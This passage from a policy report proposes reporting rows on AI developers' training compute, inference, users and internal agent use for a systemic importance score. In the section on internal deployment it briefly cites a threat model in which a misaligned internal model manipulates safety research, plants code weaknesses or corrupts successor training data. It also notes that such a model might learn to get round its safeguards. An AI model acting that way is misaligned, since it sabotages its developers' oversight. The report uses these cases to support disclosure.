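Suppose the invented developer's largest model uses 400 billion parameters for each token and learned from 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The hardware method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

**training compute = chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × seconds**

If the developer trained the model on 50,000 chips for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds, the result is:

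50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The hardware figure is 8% higher, but neither figure is a mistake. The design formula leaves out some of the arithmetic, while the hardware formula depends on an average speed that the developer has to measure or guess. Chips also sometimes repeat calculations to save memory, and the hardware figure can include these repeats, while the design figure excludes them.

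In California and New York, the choice of method could determine whether this counts as a frontier model, because the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP lies between the two results. The choice would usually matter less for a score. If a developer with a true share of 30% overstated its compute by 8%, its share would rise to 31.6%, adding about 160 points. With buckets 2,000 points wide, that would rarely move it to a different bucket.

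Vague definitions can cause far larger errors than the choice of method. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the invented model had 2 trillion parameters in total, a developer that put all of them into the formula would get 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the correct figure. A developer that counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation instead of two would report half the correct figure.

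The hardware method is better for calculating a firm's yearly total. It works for any job on the chips, including failed experiments and inference, whereas the design method would need parameter and token counts for thousands of jobs. But *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* warns that companies may not track exactly how much compute they use, even for training.

### How the European Commission counts

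The most detailed official rules for estimating training compute are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). They aren't legally binding, but they guide the Commission's enforcement, which began on August 2, 2026, according to the Commission's summary web page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

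Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as potentially posing systemic risk unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer has to estimate the total before the main training run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The European Commission (2025) asks for the figure to two significant digits, with a description of how the developer arrived at it.

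As a general rule, developers count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The table shows how the Commission applies this rule. Synthetic data is training material that an AI model generates, and distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, called the parent. A reward model is a separate model that grades outputs during training.

| Computation | Does the developer have to count it? |
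|---|---|
| Main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data it throws away | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters it merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
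| Training reward models | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

For models below the systemic-risk level, the Commission uses a narrower definition that covers only computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. So an authority that added up the figures for all of a company's models would be mixing two definitions.

The rule on synthetic data can change the result substantially. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, because the chips don't have to calculate adjustments. Suppose the invented developer had another private model of the same size write 50 trillion tokens and used the best 5 trillion in its training data. Generating all 50 trillion took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which raises the design estimate from 9.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.36 × 10²⁶. If the developer could leave out the discarded tokens, the total would be only 1.0 × 10²⁶. If it posted the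 synthetic data online for anyone to use, it wouldn't have to count any of the computation used to generate it.

The Commission lets developers choose their method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. That margin is reasonable for a threshold, since most models will be well above or below it, but it's too loose for a ranking. If the true figure is 1.0 × 10²⁶, a developer could report anything from 0.77 × 10²⁶ to 1.43 × 10²⁶. If three developers had identical true figures, and one reported the highest permitted number while the other two reported the lowest, the first would score 4,815 points instead of 3,333.

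The Commission generally treats a company that modifies another company's model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the invented model, a third is 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company that used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify the invented model would therefore become a provider only if it didn't know the original figure and couldn't estimate it.

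When the original developer keeps training its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, however long the training continues, so the running total of computation can grow for years. An authority that added up these totals every year would count the original training run again each time, so a yearly score needs the computation done that year.

The Commission's research center had asked outside researchers to study these questions. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to updating a model's parameters, unless it meets clear criteria for exclusion. They said they had worked from limited data and informal conversations with AI company employees, and thought they would have given different advice a year earlier. Any template for developers would probably need changes just as often.

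The threshold has aged quickly. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross 10²⁵ FLOP within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to raising the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to be ready to replace a metric as well as update its threshold. A score based on shares wouldn't become outdated as compute use grows, because the denominator grows with the industry. It would still need a new metric if compute stopped being a good indicator of how much people rely on a developer.

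### The American plan for quarterly reports

The US government once planned to collect quarterly figures on training runs and chip capacity. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose models and from anyone acquiring a large computing cluster. The department sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, and in September it proposed permanent rules in the Federal Register (2024).

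A company would have had to notify the department of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and of any cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second and network connections faster than 300 gigabits per second. The notice would have covered the past quarter and plans for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions on topics such as security and safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The department expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. It would have kept the answers confidential.

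Some of the definitions would still be useful. The department would have counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. It also specified peak speed "without sparsity", which would stop companies from using the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros.

The reports wouldn't have been enough for a score, though. The cluster threshold equals 100,000 of the invented developer's chips, so a company with five separate clusters of 90,000 chips wouldn't have had to report any of them. The topics listed for the follow-up questions also didn't include the amount of inference. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested going further, with continuous, anonymized usage reports from the largest data centers. These reports were meant to catch secret training runs, but they could also have supplied yearly totals.

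The rule seems never to have taken effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024. President Trump revoked the underlying order two months later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the order proved that governments can run a reporting system based on compute. That seems too generous, since the department had carried out one survey and never received a regular quarterly report. The episode shows that a government could write workable definitions in less than a year, and that a president can quickly end reporting duties based on an executive order.

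### Chips that two companies could count

Suppose a cloud company owns 100,000 chips. It uses 60,000 for its own AI models and rents out the other 40,000 to a developer, which also has 20,000 of its own. If each company reports every chip it owns or rents from others, the cloud company reports 100,000 and the developer reports 60,000. The 40,000 rented chips are counted twice, so the total is 160,000 instead of 120,000, and the developer's share is 37.5% instead of 50%.

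The obvious solution is to require the company that decides what runs on a chip to report that chip. Each company would then report 60,000 chips. Large cloud companies such as Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, so both parties to a rental contract could easily be in the sample, and the authority could compare their figures.

This rule gives a strange result when a cloud company sells access to someone else's model. The cloud company runs the chips, but its customers depend on the developer's model. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's use of OpenAI models could add around 25% to OpenAI's total. A score for developers should assign this inference to the company that made the model, on a separate row to avoid double counting. If the developer doesn't know the figure, the cloud company would have to supply it. A failure of the cloud company's data centers would cut off the same customers,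 but measuring that risk would require a ranking of cloud companies.

If a developer lets anyone download a model, people can run it on their own machines, and nobody has a complete count of the computation they use. The template should leave this computation out rather than rely on guesses, even though the omission would make companies that give their models away look less important than they are.

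Joint ventures raise a similar problem. If two companies train a model together and both report the whole run, the denominator includes it twice. For the duties in the AI Act, the European Commission decides case by case who counts as the provider, usually the consortium's coordinator but sometimes the consortium itself. That makes sense for assigning responsibility for a model, but in a score it could attribute all the computation to one partner and none to the other. If one partner controls the venture, a template could follow the practice for banking groups and include the whole run in that partner's report. Otherwise, the partners could divide the run by the chip time each contributed. They would have to report the same split, with shares adding up to 100%.

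### Computation that fits more than one row

Distillation lets a developer benefit from computation that another company paid for. Suppose a small company uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model on answers from a rival's model, which took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The small company's model might be much better than its own training compute would suggest. Adding the rival's 10²⁶ FLOP to the small company's report would correct for that, but the rival has already reported it, so the denominator would count it twice. The Commission's decision to exclude the parent model's training is therefore right for a firm's score too.

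The compute used to generate the answers is harder to assign, because both companies could count it. The rival ran the chips, so it would report the work as inference for a customer. Under the Commission's rule on private synthetic data, the small company would also count it as part of its own training compute. Both counts make sense when describing the models, but yearly totals for firms should include the compute only once. Under the rule that whoever runs the chips reports the compute, the rival would include it.

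Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference inside one company. The model produces many attempts at a task, a program or another model grades them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. Suppose the invented model generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and the developer trains it on the best quarter. Generating all the attempts takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the training takes 6 × 10²⁴. A developer that counted only the training step would report less than half of the 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP the process took.

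The Commission's approach counts the computation used to generate attempts, including those the developer discards. It excludes training a reward model but doesn't specifically mention running one, which a developer should probably count under the general rule. Erben and colleagues point out that the boundary between training and inference is getting harder to draw, as developers rely more on synthetic data and on methods in which models learn from their own output.

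The boundary between training and inference matters much less for a firm's total than it does for a model, because the sum is the same however the computation is classified. If the score treats training and inference as separate indicators, a simple rule is to classify each job by its purpose when it ran. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning would count as training, and answering a customer would count as inference even if the developer later trained a model on the conversation.

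Number formats complicate the hardware method. Chips can store each number in 16 bits, for example, or in 8, which is less precise but faster. Suppose the invented developer's chips do 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. If it trained its model with 8-bit numbers but used the 16-bit speed in the formula, it would report half the correct amount of compute.

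The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format, even though an 8-bit operation is easier for a chip than a 16-bit one. If a developer switched to 8 bits and served the same customers with the same model, it would do about the same number of operations on fewer chips. Counting operations equally would keep its figure about the same, which is appropriate because its customers would depend on it just as much as before. Capacity, however, describes what the chips could do, and the same chips would appear twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The template should therefore require all companies to report capacity at 16 bits.

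### Proposed rows for the template

The rows below are a proposal based on these rules. "Own use" covers every chip, owned or rented, whose work the corporate group decides. It excludes chips the group rents to others.

| Row | Item | Unit | Perimeter | Period | Confidential or public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training, experiments and generation of training data | FLOP | Own use, plus the agreed share of joint runs | Calendar year | Public after two years |
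| 2 | Part of row 1 that went into final training runs | FLOP | Same as row 1 | Calendar year | Confidential |
| 3 | Inference for customers | FLOP | Own use | Calendar year | Confidential |
| 4 | Inference for the company's own staff and systems | FLOP | Own use | Calendar year | Confidential |
| 5 | Inference that partners run on the developer's models | FLOP | Cloud companies that sell access under contract | Calendar year | Confidential |
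| 6 | Total inference (rows 3 to 5) | FLOP | Own use and partners | Calendar year | Public after two years |
| 7 | Installed capacity | FLOP per second, at 16 bits and without sparsity | Own use | Average of four quarter-ends | Confidential |
| 8 | Share of operations in each number format | Percent | Own use | Calendar year | Confidential |
| 9 | Training compute of the largest model | FLOP, two significant digits | One model, under the Commission's rules | From the start of training to December 31 | Confidential |
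| 10 | Method and possible error | Text and percent | Rows 1 to 9 | Calendar year | Confidential |

Only rows 1 and 6 would count toward the score, each as a separate indicator. A cloud company that develops its own models would report to the authority any inference it runs for another developer, but would not include it in its own row 3.

The other figures would help the authority find mistakes and test changes to the score. For example, the workbook could divide a company's yearly computation by what its chips could have done at full speed. For the invented developer, 25 × 10²⁶ FLOP divided by a possible 63 × 10²⁶ gives 40%. Once the figures are adjusted for number formats, a result above 100% would be impossible, so the workbook could display an error, as the banks' template does. Averaging capacity over four dates would make window dressing harder, since a company could otherwise end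 a rental contract in December and start a new one in January.

Row 9 would let the authority compare a developer's report with its filing at the European AI Office. Developers already notify the office of their largest models through a confidential platform called EU SEND, so those that have filed would mostly be copying a number they had already worked out. For rows 1 to 8, developers would need records of every job run on their chips from January 1 of the first reporting year.

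## Deployment and users as reported indicators

Two developers with the same yearly inference compute could matter to the world in very different ways. If people use one developer's models mostly to make pictures for fun, and hospitals use the other's to schedule operations, a week-long outage would annoy the first developer's users but could kill patients at the hospitals that rely on the second. A score therefore also needs figures on who uses a developer's models and what for. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to choose a metric that suits the goal of their policy, and give the number of users as an example of a measure of downstream impact.

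### Seven things an authority could count

AI agents now do some of the work, carrying out tasks over many steps without a person directing each step. An agent hour is one hour of such work by one agent, so ten agents working in parallel for an hour make ten agent hours.

| Measure | What it shows about a failure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Active people, per week or month | How many people would notice an outage or could see a harmful answer | How badly they need the service |
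| Accounts | Roughly the same, from records every company has | People who have several accounts or share one |
| Business customers | How many organizations would need a substitute | Their size: a bakery and a national bank each count once |
| Applications built on a model | How far an outage would spread to people who have never heard of the developer | Whether anybody uses the applications |
| Tokens processed | How much work would stop | What the work was for |
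| Agent hours | How much a model does while nobody is steering it | How fast the agent works and how much it could damage |
| Dependence by critical sectors | Whether hospitals, banks and power grids could keep running | Harm to everyone else |

These measures can quickly diverge. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in its *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) that its Gemini app had 650 million monthly active users and that its models processed seven billion tokens a minute "via direct API use by our customers". An API lets other companies' software send requests to a model. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a year later the app had passed 1 billion monthly users and API traffic had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. App users had grown by about half while API traffic had more than quadrupled, so an authority that counted only app users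 would have missed most of the change.

Token totals and customer spending share a weakness with inference compute, because they fall when a model becomes more efficient, even if customers rely on it as much as before. Anthropic claims in its prospectus that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with the previous version, as reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Agent hours would also fall if agents got faster.

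Dependence by critical sectors is the indicator closest to what a systemic importance score is meant to measure, but it is also the hardest to report. A developer knows that a hospital pays it, but not whether the hospital uses the model to draft letters or to decide which patients a doctor sees first. Only the hospital knows that and how long it could manage without the model, so an authority would have to ask customers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks and insurers to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Supervisors could ask them to mark the contracts that involve an AI model, but hospitals would need a new form.

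### What four companies publish

OpenAI gave its latest user count at a press briefing that Bloomberg covered, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Google and Meta announce their numbers with their quarterly results. In October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts how many people had signed up for Muse, a personal AI agent that the company launched in August (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). The figure for Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine, comes from Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. Anthropic's prospectus counts customers by how much they spend, and there appears to be no current public count of Claude users.

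| Company | Figure | What the company counts | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than 1.2 billion | Weekly active users of ChatGPT | A week, reported December 2026 | DoNews |
| Google | 1 billion | Monthly users of the Gemini app | A month, reported October 2026 | Rijo |
| Google | More than 1 billion | Monthly users of AI Mode | A month, reported July 2026 | Free Press Journal |
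| Meta | More than 10 million | People in the US and Canada who have set up Muse accounts | Since the launch in August | Veiga |
| Meta | 3.64 billion | Daily active users of its "family of apps", such as Facebook and WhatsApp | A day, reported October 2026 | Veiga |
| Anthropic | 11,900 | Customers that spend more than $100,000 | Reported October 2026 | Rijo |

The figures in this column can't be added together because they mix weekly and monthly counts, which can differ even for equally popular products. Suppose 100 people use chatbot A every day, and another 100 each use chatbot B once in a four-week month, spread evenly over the weeks. Both have 100 monthly users, but A has 100 weekly users and B has 25. The table therefore understates OpenAI's lead over Google, because OpenAI's figure is weekly and Google's is monthly.

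Meta's figure of 10 million is the number of sign-ups over a month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings*. It includes anyone who opened an account and never returned.

Google's two user counts overlap. In July, the Gemini app had 950 million monthly users and AI Mode had more than 1 billion. Together they had at least 1.95 billion different users if no one used both, but only a little over 1 billion if everyone who used the app also used AI Mode. Google's search engine also makes it harder to tell who is using AI. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, described "one seamless search experience" across AI Mode and AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with ordinary search results. Someone who looks up a train time can therefore see a summary without having chosen to use a model.

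The definition matters most for Meta. The table shows the scores an authority would get from OpenAI's 1.2 billion, the Gemini app's 1 billion and each of Meta's figures if it left out Anthropic and treated weekly, monthly and daily counts as equivalent.

| Figure used for Meta | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million Muse accounts | 5,430 | 4,525 | 45 |
| 3.64 billion daily users of its apps | 2,055 | 1,712 | 6,233 |

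Meta ranks last by the small number and first by the large one. The small number leaves out people who use Meta's other AI features, and the large one includes many who use none, so the right number must lie between them. A sensible rule would count a person only if they sent a model at least one request during the month, in any product. That would leave out the person with the train timetable and include someone who asks an assistant a question inside WhatsApp.

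Companies also choose which users to count. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) covers only individual plans, so a worker whose employer pays for ChatGPT isn't in its data. Product lines also change, as when Anthropic began merging its chat assistant with its agent for office work in September 2026. If a template had a separate user count for each product, a merger like this would lower the company's total, because people who had used both products would now count once. Counting each person once across the whole company avoids that.

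A person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini belongs in both companies' figures, because the denominator is a sum over firms and doesn't have to equal the number of people in the world. This kind of double counting does no harm, though it slightly exaggerates how much an outage at either company would affect that person, who could use the other service.

OpenAI has also said that ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five that Google handles. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that the company hasn't explained how it made the comparison.

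### Europe's twice-yearly count

The European Union already makes online services publish a user count. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms, a search engine must publish its average monthly active recipients in the EU at least every six months, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A service with 45 million or more recipients, about a tenth of the EU's population, can be designated as "very large". A designated service must assess the risks it poses to society, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* puts the number of designated services at 28.

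The act defines an active recipient of a search engine as someone who has entered a query and seen the results. Under Recital 77, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the act, companies should where possible count a person once even if they use both the website and the app. Companies don't have to track anyone to do this, and they may leave out bots.

OpenAI publishes a figure for ChatGPT search, the part of the chatbot that looks things up on the web. The figures published so far cover five half-year periods.

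| Six months ending | Average monthly recipients in the EU |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The two oldest numbers are in Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search grows rapidly in Europe*, and the newest is in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. OpenAI says its figure "should not be relied upon or used for other purposes". Scoring developers would be one of those other purposes, so an authority that wanted to do so would need its own legal power to ask developers for figures.

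ChatGPT search passed the threshold by a wide margin in the half-year to September 2025, but the European Commission didn't designate it until August 31, 2026. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported in April that the Commission was still assessing the matter. The delay was over how to classify ChatGPT rather than how many users it had. A Commission spokesman said language models had to be judged "case-by-case", according to GDN Online, because lawmakers had written the act before chatbots became popular and it wasn't obvious that ChatGPT was a search engine. The Commission eventually decided that it was one, because it can answer questions and search the web (Search Engine Journal). According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the stricter duties apply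 by January 2027, about fifteen months after the end of the half-year in which ChatGPT search passed the threshold.

People still disagree about which users should count. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the 159.1 million search users were "only a slice" of ChatGPT's users in the EU, since many conversations never involve a web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", but its decision doesn't appear to separate the functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They see a case for treating the chat function as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess, though the question remains unsettled.

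Zalando, a German online fashion shop, took a similar dispute to court. About 83 million people a month visited its site, but Zalando sells its own stock alongside goods from other sellers, and only the other sellers' part of the business makes it a platform under the act. It scaled its visitors down by those sellers' share of sales and arrived at about 31 million, below the threshold. In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected this estimate, ruling that the Commission could count all 83 million because Zalando couldn't show which visitors had seen only its own goods. The same principle would suit a template for AI developers. A company that can't separate the people who used a model from those who didn't would report the larger number, which would give it a good reason to keep proper records.

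Some services are so close to the threshold of 45 million users that small errors matter. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Roblox, a gaming platform, declared 46.6 million users in the EU. If 3.5% of those were second accounts of people already counted, the true number was below 45 million. A six-month average also understates the current use of a fast-growing service. If monthly users rise steadily from 30 million in the first month to 60 million in the sixth, the average is only 45 million.

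The DSA shows that governments can make companies publish user counts on a schedule and act on the result. But these counts have gaps as inputs to a score. Each covers one service in one region, each company picks its own method within the definition, and people whose bank or hospital sends requests to a model through an API aren't counted.

### Business users under the AI Act

Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act lists the criteria the Commission should consider when deciding whether to class a model as a systemic risk even though its training compute is below the legal threshold. Most of the criteria concern the model itself, such as its size, training data and test results. But a model is also presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. The number of registered end users is another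 criterion, but it has no threshold.

"Made available to" is a weak test, because a developer arguably meets it as soon as a cloud company with 10,000 business customers offers the model, even if no one has tried it. A score would need to count customers that sent requests. The rule also applies to each model separately, so a company whose customers are spread over five models could stay under 10,000 on each, while a customer that used all five would appear in all five counts.

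A "business user" could be a company or an individual employee. OpenAI said in February 2026 that more than 9 million paying business users relied on ChatGPT, according to DoNews. If it meant individual employees, one large company could account for 10,000 of them. The word "established" in the annex suggests that the lawmakers meant companies. A template could remove the doubt by asking for a count of legal entities, which have registration numbers.

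Counting customers by spending, as Anthropic does, has the opposite bias from counting them all equally, because it can miss customers that depend on a model but pay little. According to Rijo, employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each office worker who uses Claude's business plan for tasks other than coding. A clinic with 100 such workers would pay less than $90,000 a year, so it would probably fall short of the $100,000 mark, however much it relied on the model.

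### Models with no outside users

All these measures give zero for a model that a developer keeps to itself. Zero is reasonable for the risk of an outage, which nobody outside the company would notice, but it badly understates other risks. Thieves could steal an unreleased model that is more capable than anything on sale. An unreleased model could also harm the public later if it helps to build its successor, which might have a billion users. Charnock and colleagues warn that such a model, if it had been tampered with or pursued goals its developer didn't intend, could manipulate safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the next model's training data.

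Developers have strong reasons to rely more on such models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning building AI that improves AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. This is one commentator's reading of a long document, but it fits what the leading companies have been doing.

Counting internal use can reverse a ranking. Suppose developer A has 900 million users and its internal agents work 2 million hours a year, while developer B has 100 million users and 18 million internal agent hours. A scores 9,000 on users and B scores 1,000. On internal agent hours, the scores are reversed. If the two indicators have equal weight, the developers tie at 5,000. If users count three times as much, A ranks higher, with 7,000 to B's 3,000. Data cannot settle which weights are right, because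 the choice depends on whether one worries more about a sudden outage or about AI agents doing privileged work unsupervised.

Charnock and colleagues give the most detailed proposal for what developers should disclose about internal deployment. They sort the items into four categories and consider the benefits and risks of each. The last column below marks the items that a company could report as a number.

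| Category | Main benefit of disclosure | Main risk | Possible numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: how internal models relate to public ones and what more they can do | Outsiders can judge how dangerous the models might be and how fast progress is inside the company | Rivals learn about research plans and may speed up their own; some tests are costly to run | Test scores; share of internal inference |
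| Usage: which tasks the models do, and with how much supervision | Outsiders can estimate how large an accident could become | Reveals working methods and could attract criticism | Time without human steering; share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews |
| Safety mitigations: monitoring and other safeguards, and how the company tests them | Experts can find weak points, and the public gets some assurance | Attackers, or the model itself, could learn how to get round the safeguards | Scores on tests for unwanted behavior |
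| Governance: banned uses, rules for staff, who has access | Outsiders can judge the risk from insiders and who controls the models | Embarrassment; a company may look less closely at itself, or point to a worse rival as an excuse | Number of staff with access; number of incidents |

They think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. This seems right for research plans and safeguards. It works less well for embarrassment, as they concede, because a confidential report keeps a bad practice out of the newspapers but still reveals it to the regulator. One could reply that regulators are supposed to learn about bad practices.

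To limit the burden, they name four items that developers should disclose first: the worrying behaviors a company watches for and how it would respond, how internal models go beyond public ones, the safeguards in place, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. Only the last is a number, and like the share of internal inference, it doesn't show amounts. For scoring, the template should therefore include both the number of changes reviewed and the total number of changes.

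Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how many internal deployments a company has running at once, how long each has lasted and how long the tasks are. They decided that these mattered less than what the models do and how the company monitors them. That's probably correct for judging safety, but a ranking needs amounts, and the items they set aside are closer to amounts. The number of deployments would be a poor measure, because a company could count 10,000 agents running one model as a single deployment. Total agent hours would avoid this problem.

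One proposal is for developers to file a new report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. That schedule would fit the quarterly risk summaries California already requires. A yearly indicator could be the sum of four quarters.

Charnock and colleagues believe that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because false claims would leave a written record. This is plausible for descriptions of safety practices. But if reporting more agents brought burdensome duties, developers would be much more tempted to leave some out, and few outsiders could notice.

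### Accounts, agents, resellers and downloads

One person may have several accounts, such as a personal one, a work one and an old one under a forgotten address. Suppose developers A and B each have 300 million users, but A's users average 1.5 accounts each and B's have one. If both report accounts, A reports 450 million and scores 6,000 instead of 5,000. Matching accounts by phone number or payment card would fix some of this but reduce privacy. A less intrusive way is to survey a sample of users, estimate the average number of accounts per person, and divide the total number of accounts by that average. The developer would report both the number of accounts and the estimated number of users, with an explanation like the one banks give when they select "Estimated value". The correction would change developers' shares only if the average differed between them.

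A city council could run one agent on one account to answer a thousand residents' questions about benefits. A count of people would add one for the council, or none if no employee sends the agent requests. A programmer who runs a thousand agents at once would also add one. The simplest rule is never to count an agent as a person, to count the council as a business customer, and to record the agent's work in agent hours. The residents would then not appear in any row unless the council says that an essential service depends on the model. If asked how many people its customers' services reach, the developer would have to make the number up, because it can't see them.

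Customers can be counted twice when a model is also resold through a cloud platform. If 10,000 companies buy Claude directly from Anthropic, 10,000 buy it through Amazon's cloud platform and 4,000 of these companies do both, Anthropic has 16,000 customers. Finding the 4,000 requires comparing customer lists, which neither company wants to give the other. Each could instead send its list, with companies' registration numbers, to the authority, which could remove the duplicates. This would still miss a hospital that buys its records software from a vendor that buys Claude through Amazon. The hospital may not know that it depends on Anthropic, but the vendor does, so a questionnaire for critical sectors should require hospitals to ask their software suppliers.

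**Downloaded weights.** A developer can't count the people who run its model from downloaded weights (the trained parameters). The number of downloads is a poor substitute, because one download can serve a million people and an automatic test can fetch the same file every night. Leaving these users out matters less for failures such as the developer's bankruptcy or a power loss at its data centers, because the copies would keep working. It matters more for hidden flaws, because a developer can correct a model on its own servers in an afternoon but can't recall downloaded copies. The template should therefore record downloads without scoring them, and an authority concerned mainly with flaws would have to find another measure of how widely people use the copies.

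### Proposed template rows

These rows are a proposal and continue the numbering of the compute rows. "Privileged work" is AI research and similar work, as Charnock and colleagues define it.

| Row | Item | Unit | Perimeter | Period | Confidential or public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | People who sent at least one request to a model | People | All the group's products worldwide, each person once | Average of twelve months | Public at once |
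| 12 | Accounts that sent at least one request | Accounts | Same as row 11 | Average of twelve months | Confidential |
| 13 | Business customers that sent at least one request | Legal entities | Direct and through cloud companies, each once | Calendar year | Confidential |
| 14 | Customers that cannot run an essential service for 24 hours without the developer's models | Legal entities in agreed critical sectors | Direct, through cloud companies and through software suppliers | December 31 | Public after two years |
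| 15 | Tokens processed for customers, with input and output separate | Tokens | Own service and cloud companies | Calendar year | Confidential |
| 16 | Agent hours for customers | Hours | Same as row 15 | Calendar year | Confidential |
| 17 | Agent hours of privileged work inside the company | Hours | All models, released or not | Calendar year, by quarter | Public after two years |
| 18 | Staff and contractors with access to unreleased models | People | Whole group | Average of four quarter-ends | Confidential |
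| 19 | Changes to the training process, and how many of them a human expert reviewed | Two counts | All models above the legal compute thresholds | Calendar year | Confidential |
| 20 | Downloads of published weights | Downloads | The developer's own pages, including those on other sites | Calendar year | Public at once |
| 21 | Method and possible error | Text and percent | Rows 11 to 20 | Calendar year | Confidential |

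Only rows 11, 14 and 17 would count toward the score. Business customers vary too much in size for row 13 to be very informative by itself, and token counts mostly duplicate the measure of inference compute. Applications have no row because nobody could tell a working product from an abandoned experiment without asking the customer.

The authority would collect customers' answers and add them up for each developer to produce row 14. A bank that could switch to a second supplier within a day would not count, so a developer's figure could fall because its customers had prepared well. That seems right, since the row is meant to measure how much damage a developer's failure would do.

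Row 17, internal agent hours, is the least certain of the three indicators. The total in row 6 already includes internal inference, but at most developers customers' use would be much larger, so internal work needs its own indicator. However, faster agents would record fewer hours for the same work. The authority could check for this by comparing row 17 with internal inference in row 4. If a developer's agent hours fell while its internal compute kept rising, its agents had probably become faster or larger, or it had stopped counting some of them.

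## How reported figures could be checked

A developer can report a misleading figure by accident, by choosing a convenient reading of the instructions, or on purpose, and each problem needs a different safeguard. It might forget to count the chips of a company it bought in October. It might decide that an agent waiting for an answer isn't working, and leave the waiting time out of its agent hours. Or it might return 50,000 rented chips in December and rent them again in January, so that its figure is correct but misleading.

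| Problem | What helps most | What helps little |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Automatic checks in the workbook, comparison with other records, time to correct figures | Fines, because nobody meant to report a wrong number |
| Convenient interpretation | Tighter definitions, a note on method, rulings that apply to every developer | A signed statement, because the signer may sincerely believe the figure |
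| False figure | Outside audit, records that other companies hold, penalties | Longer instructions |
| Temporary change | Averages or yearly totals instead of a single date | An audit, because the figure is correct |

The temporary change is window dressing, and the best evidence on it comes from banks.

### What a bank gains by shrinking in December

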